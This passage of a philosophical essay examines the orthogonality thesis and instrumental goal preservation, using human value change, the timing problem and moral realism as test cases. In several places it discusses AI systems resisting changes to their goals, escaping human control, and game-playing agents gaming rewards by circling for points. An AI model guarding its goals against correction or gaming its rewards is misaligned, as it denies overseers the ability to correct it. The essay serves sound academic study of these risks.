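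Nadia may have done the same. Perhaps she saw that people admire those who really care about the dying, tried to become such a person, and succeeded. The approval reading would then be true of her decision to change, and the new-end reading would be true of her now. This also bears on the regress problem, since she would have judged the new end by her old one but would no longer hold it for the sake of the old one.

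An agent that changes its goal for good reasons can still end up with a goal opposed to its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine that a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants thumbtacks form an alliance. To trust each other, both come to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard they should agree, because the three together could make an enormous number of thumbtacks. The first machine then hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, even though it had good reason for both changes.

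The agent could have prevented this drift by making itself unwilling, from the first change onwards, to accept any later change that would work against its original goal. Miller and colleagues add that its ally might not trust it if the next change could easily erase its new fondness for thumbtacks. People can drift from their original ends in the same way, and most have no safeguard against it. A student might join a political party to help the poor, come to care about the party for its own sake, and then learn to despise the poor people who vote against it.

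### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational even if it has none of these special reasons. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation is about means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality by failing to take a required means to a goal it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it.

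Suppose Ruth wants to walk across Spain next summer for its own sake. She knows that if she spends the winter with her brother, he will talk her out of caring about it. She stays with him anyway, loses interest, and spends the summer at home. She saved and trained for the walk while she wanted to do it, and by the time she failed to do it, she no longer wanted to. So she seems never to have failed to do what the goal required while she had it.

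An obvious objection is that Ruth acted irrationally in the winter, because she still wanted to walk across Spain and knew that staying with her brother would prevent it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need later. If Ruth had spent her savings on a car, for example, she would have wanted to go to Spain in the summer and been unable to afford it. But they think losing the goal itself is different, because there will never be a time when she wants to go and has failed to.

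This reply seems to confuse taking the means to a goal with avoiding the experience of failure. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be safe next year, and someone offers him money to take a pill that will make him indifferent to her. If he takes it, he will not mind next year if she comes to harm. But he wants her to be safe, not to avoid minding, and he can see today that she will be less safe if he stops looking after her. If her safety were his only concern, taking the pill would be irrational now, while he still cares about her.

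The reply is more convincing about ends that people want only while they are interested. Someone halfway through a crossword wants to finish it, but if she expects to lose interest by lunchtime, she has no reason to prevent that. If Ruth's desire to walk across Spain is like this, she has done nothing irrational by visiting her brother. Whether an agent has a reason to keep an end therefore depends partly on whether it wants the thing regardless of what it will want later.

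Some philosophers defend a wide-scope interpretation of instrumental rationality, on which it forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone with this combination can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Critics object that these are not equally rational. For example, a smoker who wants to be healthy should not become coherent by ceasing to believe that smoking is bad for her.

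The wide-scope interpretation only partly helps Southan and colleagues. It allows Ruth to drop her plan. But if she still intends to walk across Spain, believes she must avoid her brother to do it, and sets off for his house, she has the combination of attitudes the interpretation forbids.

Another objection is that a goal an agent would happily lose is hardly a goal at all. Southan and colleagues reasonably count as a goal anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because supporters of Bostrom's argument want it to cover every superintelligence, including one that feels nothing and is unlike us. If such a machine could pursue a goal without caring whether anyone achieved it later, instrumental rationality would give it no reason to keep the goal. But it would also struggle with any plan that took more than a moment, because it would not care at the start how the plan turned out.

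Southan and colleagues make a modest claim. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that machines will abandon their goals. An agent might also have other reasons to keep a goal. A woman who gives up an ambition that made her life go well may have made a mistake, even if she was not instrumentally irrational.

### Why people let their ends change

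People do not seem to guard their ends as the argument for goal preservation would lead us to expect. Most think it normal, and often good, for their values to change over the years.

Bostrom suggests that this is often because we do not know precisely what our final goals are. Someone who is unsure what she wants has good reason to remain open to finding out. This explains why she would let her beliefs about her ends change, but not why she would let the ends themselves change. If she inherited a locked chest, not knowing what was in it would give her no reason to let strangers swap the contents. Bostrom's explanation works better if people cannot tell a change in their ends from a change in their beliefs about them. Nadia may have felt that she was discovering what she had always cared about, in which case she would not have tried to prevent the change.

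In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes argues that whether an agent wants to keep its desires depends on where its attitudes to them come from. An agent that plans ahead and cares only about things in the world will want to keep a desire mainly because having it makes the desired outcome more likely. If it wants to cure cancer, it will want to keep wanting that until someone finds a cure. Byrnes thinks people's attitudes to their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward, which leads us to endorse the desires that our friends and idols would admire. He argues that this puts no particular pressure on us to preserve our desires. If the people we admire would think well of someone whose desires change over time, we generally want that for ourselves.

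Byrnes illustrates how people judge such changes with the joke "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed". This fits his view because the same change sounds admirable or shameful depending on whose it is. But approval can also keep people's ends from changing. Byrnes thinks an eighteen-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years takes a chemistry class now because the plan already makes him proud. People in a monastery or a strict political party admire those who never waver, so on his theory they would be expected to guard their values carefully. His explanation predicts that people's readiness to change depends on whom they admire, and researchers could test this by following people who move from one such group to another.

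A third possibility is that people have no fixed final ends to keep. Häggström thinks human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than greater intelligence. His paperclip machine has a clear goal, and the nearest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The addict seems a poor example of wholehearted commitment, since many addicts wish they did not want the drug.

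*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a forum post, describes a robot that seems to have a goal but doesn't. It shoots at anything blue that its camera detects, so an observer might conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. But if someone puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it repeatedly shoots at the hologram and ignores the projector. A robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector.

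If people were like this robot, they would have no final ends to preserve. Some human habits do resemble its shooting. But people also find another method when one fails, as Allport's reluctant mother would if one way of helping her son stopped working. More plausibly, people have final ends at any given time, but nothing guarantees they will have the same ones later. In that case the argument for goal preservation still applies to them, because whatever they want now gives them some reason to go on wanting it. We still need to explain why they so rarely act on that reason.

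Part of the explanation may be that people seldom see a change coming or know how to stop it. Nobody warned Nadia, and if her concern for the dying grew over months, there was no moment when she had to choose. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own goal is in a different position. Cases in which people can foresee a change are more revealing. Bostrom's prospective parent expects to acquire a new final end and goes ahead, but most parents would surely refuse a pill that would make them stop loving their child, even if they believed they would be happier.

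People sometimes also protect their ends in less dramatic ways. A man who wants to help the poor might turn down a highly paid job because he has seen wealth make his friends indifferent to poverty. Byrnes could say that the man is proud of refusing and imagines people admiring him for it. To test that explanation, we would have to know whether he would still refuse if everyone he respected thought he was a fool to do so.

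## What human value change can show about the orthogonality thesis

How serious a threat human value change poses to the orthogonality thesis depends on how strong a version of the thesis is meant, and writers on both sides often leave that unclear.

### From human reflection to machine reflection

Müller and Cannon appeal to human change in criticizing a well-known argument that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. That argument assumes that machines may become superintelligent, or far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, and escape our control. It also assumes the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such a machine might want something terrible. Müller and Cannon accept both assumptions, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. A machine would need general intelligence to escape our control, whereas the thesis concerns instrumental intelligence,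 or skill in finding ways to reach a given goal. They think human beings are evidence against the thesis if it is read as a claim about general intelligence. Someone whose upbringing had left him wanting nothing but paperclips could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine that surpassed us in every way should be able to as well.

Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this conclusion. A defender of the thesis could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise anything, or that they would revise their goals but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that human beings are a counterexample to all four. This refutes the claim that no intelligent agent ever revises its goals and acts on the new ones, but a machine still might not, because what some intelligent agents do need not be true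 of all of them.

Häggström considers the same four replies from the defender's side. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also accepts that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goal as what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect. People seem to reflect on their goals more than other animals do, but he admits that projecting this trend onto superintelligence would be a wild extrapolation. He disagrees mainly about revision. He argues that the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already had, so it would rarely switch except in special situations such as blackmail.

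Some of Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this picture. A general, they say, keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, which a foot soldier following orders would not do. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game. But the general wants to win the war throughout, and the adult presumably wanted the child to have fun before the game began. The general's final end would change only if she stopped wanting victory, perhaps because seeing the dead made her care more about ending the war than winning it.

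Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that it might think of bribing its opponent, or notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that it might conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Häggström answers that the machine could consider the idea, but that intelligence also helps an agent to reject falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", he argues, then keeping a promise is no better, other things being equal. If it means something like "causes less suffering", the machine can agree and carry on as before, because it does not care about suffering.

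The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates knowing and caring in the same way. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung replies that the thesis is about which goals an agent has, not what it can think. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any living person without wanting to follow the advice in them. Dung's reply seems right as a reading of Bostrom, but it assumes that a mind could understand ethics that well without being motivated by it, which many moral philosophers would dispute.

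### A goal with an escape clause

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips. Häggström replied that if a machine did switch to preserving ecosystems, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier turned up.

That could be true of a particular machine. But if Häggström would say it about any machine that switched goals, "worthier" is only a formal deeper end. For it to be more than that, the conditional goal has to affect what the machine would choose before the switch. A machine with that goal should be willing to sacrifice a few paperclips to keep its ability to look for worthier goals, while a machine that wanted only paperclips should be willing to sacrifice a few to lose that ability, since switching would mean making far fewer. Suppose a machine offered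 to give up some paperclips to have the ability removed, but before anyone accepted, an argument about ecosystems persuaded it to switch. We would have good reason to say that its final goal had changed, and Häggström's description would be wrong.

The same question applies to Nadia. An escape clause would describe her quite well if she had spent years at the bank wondering aloud whether there was something better to do with her life, but poorly if she had avoided every such conversation because she dreaded becoming a person who would give up her career.

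Häggström also concedes more than he may seem to, because the thesis covers more or less any final goal, including goals with escape clauses. A superintelligent machine that kept looking for worthier ends and adopted any it found would be just as possible as one that made paperclips for ever. The thesis could therefore be true even if Müller and Cannon are right about the behaviour of many intelligent agents. Machines that revise their ends also need not arrive at the same ones. If one measured worth by the number of living species and another by the number of symmetrical objects, a long and careful search would lead them to very different goals.

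Häggström suggests that people revise their goals because they are confused about what they finally want, not because they are so intelligent. Maio and Olson found that giving reasons for their values led people to change them, unless they already had good arguments for them. This fits Häggström's suggestion, but it fits Müller and Cannon's view equally well, since the people with good arguments may have revised their values earlier. And some people who change are not obviously confused. Bostrom's prospective parent seems to understand himself well, because he does not much like children but correctly predicts that he will love his own.

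### Four claims about intelligence and goals

People who argue about orthogonality may have any of four claims in mind:

- Possibility: a highly intelligent mind could have more or less any final goal.
- Likelihood: the intelligent machines that people actually build may well have goals unrelated to human ones, because intelligence does little to make any particular goal probable.
- Stability: an agent's final goals stay the same as it becomes more intelligent.
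- No convergence: reflection does not lead all intelligent minds to the same ends.

Bostrom's thesis is the possibility claim. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people concerned about AI often defend this claim and then write as if they had established the likelihood claim. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat evidence that some goal is unlikely or unstable as proof that the thesis is false.

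### What would make a goal impossible

The possibility claim is hard to refute because it asserts only that, for any given goal, at least one possible agent has it, as Yudkowsky explains in the online encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* on Arbital. He contrasts it with "inevitablist" theses, such as the claim that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

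He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would do research, build factories and remember to eat. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would use the same reasoning, so he sees no reason it should be worse at working out how to make them.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a similar claim, with similar exceptions, and explicitly leaves out how goals develop over time. He argues that denying this claim has surprising implications. There would have to be some goal for which a human society would fail to build an effective machine with that goal, even if the society were highly motivated and had a million years and enormous resources. The society would also have to be unable to pursue the goal effectively itself, since Armstrong counts it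 as an intelligent agent too.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people connected it to a much less intelligent machine with any goal they liked, together the two would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Similarly, a rich man with a ridiculous ambition can hire the best engineers in the country, and they can use their intelligence to pursue it without sharing it. A critic could say that a real oracle would develop ends of its own and refuse to help. But Armstrong points out that the ability to predict consequences would then be available only to minds with certain goals, and it is hard to see why it would be.

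A human change of values would count against the possibility claim only if it changed a final end, because an agent whose final end never changes will still change its means. Intelligence would also have to cause the change, since grief or new friends could alter anyone's ends, however intelligent the person. And it would have to be impossible for an equally intelligent mind not to make the same change. Even if a million brilliant people gave up an end after thinking hard about it, the possibility claim would still be true of that end if one other mind could think just as well and keep it. A critic would also have to show this for a wide range of ends, since "more or less any" already allows for a few exceptions.

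Nadia's change falls far short of this standard, even on the new-end reading. A colleague as intelligent as she is could have sat at a dying father's bedside and still gone back to the bank. In fact, on this reading Nadia is a modest illustration of the thesis, because she has had two different sets of final ends with much the same intelligence.

If every human change turned out to be instrumental, that would do little to support the orthogonality thesis. Suppose Nadia and everyone else have only ever wanted approval. Then all humans, from the least to the most intelligent, would share one final end. An inevitablist could even cite this as evidence that intelligence always comes with a desire for approval. Shared evolutionary history would be a better explanation, but the fixed end still wouldn't show that an intelligent mind could have a different one. Explaining every human change as instrumental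 therefore supports at most the claim that goals stay stable, not the possibility claim.

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the standard even harder to meet, because it leaves out any special insight that leads people to better ends. What a machine can do doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent, so the definition doesn't win the argument by wording alone, though it may look that way. The Arbital entry gives the example of a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect a star's energy, which would be just as powerful if we denied that it was intelligent.

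A critic can still argue that wanting paperclips for their own sake would make a mind less capable. Perhaps it could keep such a goal only by never noticing how pointless it was, and this blind spot would damage the rest of its thinking, as believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would. Yudkowsky agrees that this would refute the strong form of the thesis, which says that such a mind needs no defect at all. But he doubts the comparison, because wanting paperclips, unlike getting sums wrong, doesn't lead a mind to make false predictions. Human evidence could count against the strong form if it showed that people with pointless final ends reasoned badly about everything else. But Mill's miser, who wants money and has no use for it, may be an excellent investor.

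In the comments on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to readers who were 99 per cent confident in the thesis. He thought it might fail, but that if it did, human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goals an efficient mind could not have.

### What intelligent machines are likely to want

Human value change has more bearing on which goals are likely than on which are possible, because a critic arguing about likelihood doesn't have to rule out every exception. It would be enough to show that greater intelligence tends to produce certain final ends. Such a tendency is compatible with the thesis as Tarsney states it, which is only that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal.

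Human beings are a poor sample for testing the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem utterly different to us but would be close neighbours among all possible minds because their brains are so alike. If intelligent people tended to acquire the same ends, the reason might be their similar brains rather than their intelligence. It is also not obvious that intelligent people do tend to acquire the same ends. Armstrong points out that famous scientists have ranged from humanitarians such as Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few did real evil. These are only anecdotes, but they include more variety than a critic of the thesis would expect if intelligence had a strong effect on ends.

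*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a good reason to expect animals and people to care about food and safety, but it does not show that a machine with a different history would care about the same things, or that thinking harder would change what an organism ultimately wants.

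*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) analyses the bad decisions that machines make in science fiction and concludes that common sense comes naturally with general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. It presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But an unlikely scenario is still possible, and common sense is an ability, so a machine could know that nobody wants so many paperclips and keep making them anyway.

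The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument of this kind. As Dung explains, Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung notes that this would not strictly contradict the thesis, because Railton does not say that every superintelligence must be moral. Dung also thinks the argument leaves a gap between understanding what is right and wanting to do it. The gap is real, but Railton's hypothesis could still matter a lot in practice if that understanding and desire usually develop together, as they seem to in most children.

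Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to earn almost any reward very well, including a pointless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the game. Dung infers that the reward determines the system's final goal and that the system's skill is independent of that goal. If Turner is right that a reward strengthens whatever led to it, a trained system need not want the reward itself, so Dung's evidence is clearer about behaviour than about ends. Dung also leaves open whether engineers could use any reward to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If only a few kinds of reward would work, intelligence and goals would be connected.

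### Whether goals survive growing intelligence

A single human who changed a final end by reasoning would refute the claim that intelligent agents never do so. The usual claim is only that an intelligent agent will normally keep its ends because doing so helps to achieve them, and Southan and colleagues dispute even that. The orthogonality thesis, as a claim about which agents are possible, doesn't depend on whether intelligent agents normally keep their ends. The Arbital entry allows that people might build agents whose apparent goals shift as the agents become more intelligent.

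A change in someone's values would count against stability only if it came from growing intelligence, and few changes in adults do. Children do become more intelligent as they grow up, and many of their ends change too. But they also go through puberty, make friends and take on responsibilities, so it is hard to know how much of the change comes from better thinking.

Dung considers the objection that people regularly revise their final goals and offers two replies. The first is that we could take people's final goals to be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems unconvincing, because if only such drives count as final ends, Allport's reluctant mother has no final end concerning her son. People on hunger strike also show that a drive can persist without being what someone wants most. The second reply is that human beings and AI systems are very different,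 so intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in us. This is more plausible, but it also implies that finding that human ends never change would tell us little about machines.

The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to making paperclips is possible but doubts that it would last. As the machine learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to compete with machines that cared directly about becoming more intelligent and didn't have to keep reinterpreting their goal. The post offers human values as weak evidence that goals broaden as thinking improves. Its examples are the desire to explore, which once drew people to the next valley and now leads them to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and the desire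 for status, which now leads some people to ruin their lives over chess.

It isn't clear that an interest in astronomy or chess involves a new final end. An ancestor who wondered about the next valley may already have wanted to know what was out there, in which case astronomy satisfies the same curiosity by better means. Chess is a better example if some players keep studying it even after doing so has lost them the respect of everyone they know.

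The post's main argument is also more about competition than reflection. If machines with narrow goals lose to machines that pursue intelligence, the goals found among machines will change, even if no machine changes its own. Similarly, a religious sect that forbids its members to have children may die out while every member remains faithful. One commenter on the post doubted that the most intelligent agents would win, since ants do very well by being numerous and suited to their environment.

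### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same ends

Häggström describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, an idea he owes to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end at almost any goal. If there is one true morality and every sufficiently intelligent mind adopts it, all the paths end at the same goal. There could also be a limited number of goals where paths end, or an agent's goal might never stop changing.

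Evidence that people revise their ends does not show which of these pictures is right. It would support convergence only if people who started with different ends became more alike as they reasoned better, for reasons beyond shared biology and social pressure. Actual changes are much less uniform. Some people lose their faith after years of thought, while others find one. In Ammann's example, two people with the same vague idea of honesty could think it through carefully and come to admire different conduct. Armstrong asks why anyone who believes that machines will not keep the goals we give them should expect those goals to converge, when they could just as easily diverge.

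He also argues that convergence would have to happen even in minds that tried to prevent it. A mind that suspected greater intelligence would change its goal would do what it could to stop the change. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer that a chess computer lacks general intelligence, but they would then need to explain which part of general intelligence would make a machine care about the hungry.

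Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, offer the best explanation. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and machines have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. On this view, a machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

The realist can appeal to human history as well. Suppose that a slave trader comes to see what he is doing to his captives and gives up the trade at great cost to himself, and that people from many cultures who consider slavery carefully and honestly end up condemning it. We explain why mathematicians in different countries accept the same theorems partly by saying that the theorems are true, and the realist explains the agreement about slavery partly by saying that slavery is wrong. On this view, the trader noticed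 something that had always been a reason to stop, rather than a better way to serve his old ends, and a more intelligent being should notice more such things than we do.

This argument is serious because agreement among people who started far apart does need an explanation. But the trader, like the student who saw the film about exploited workers, may already have had the concern that the facts brought out. A mind with no sympathy might follow the same argument, agree with every fact in it and feel nothing. The realist's example includes only humans, so it cannot show what such a mind would do.

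Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not be enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and learning it would have to make the agent act accordingly. He is sceptical about this combination but does not rule it out, and he accepts that it would defeat most of his argument, including his reply to Lindenfors.

Internalism is the view that moral judgement motivates by its nature. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists think that only psychologically normal or rational people need be motivated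 by their moral judgements, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation.

Even the strongest kind of internalism may not help the realist. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she does not sincerely judge that she ought to do anything, because a sincere judgement would move her. They could say the same about a superintelligent machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would then affect how we describe the machine without ruling out its existence.

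The realist can reply that such a machine would have failed to understand something, which is odd for a mind that is supposed to understand everything better than we do. But Bostrom's definition requires only that it plan well, so the realist has to show that the missing understanding would also make it worse at planning. Dung similarly says that a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's evidence about psychopaths is relevant, but a link in human brains need not hold in every possible mind, and some human swindlers are presumably very capable.

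Even a machine with some moral motivation might not act on it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) distinguishes moral motivation from moral intention, and notes that someone can feel compassion for homeless people without forming a plan to help them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals are good, so its defenders don't have to become relativists who say that any goal is as good as any other, though Müller and Cannon suggest they might. *Orthogonality*, a dialogue from the website of the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a species of bird that has evolved to care whether the number of stones in a nest is correct. The birds consider thirteen correct but not nine. One of them explains that this is a true answer to a question their nature leads them to ask, and that an alien with other aims would not be disagreeing with them about it. A moral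 realist may be right that cruelty is not like the number of stones in a nest, but the alien could still learn which numbers the birds consider correct and have no interest in building nests.

*Against Coercion* itself argues that we can blame or praise people only because they can break moral rules, unlike laws of physics. This counts against inevitable convergence, because a machine that was a moral agent in this sense could also know what was right and do something else.
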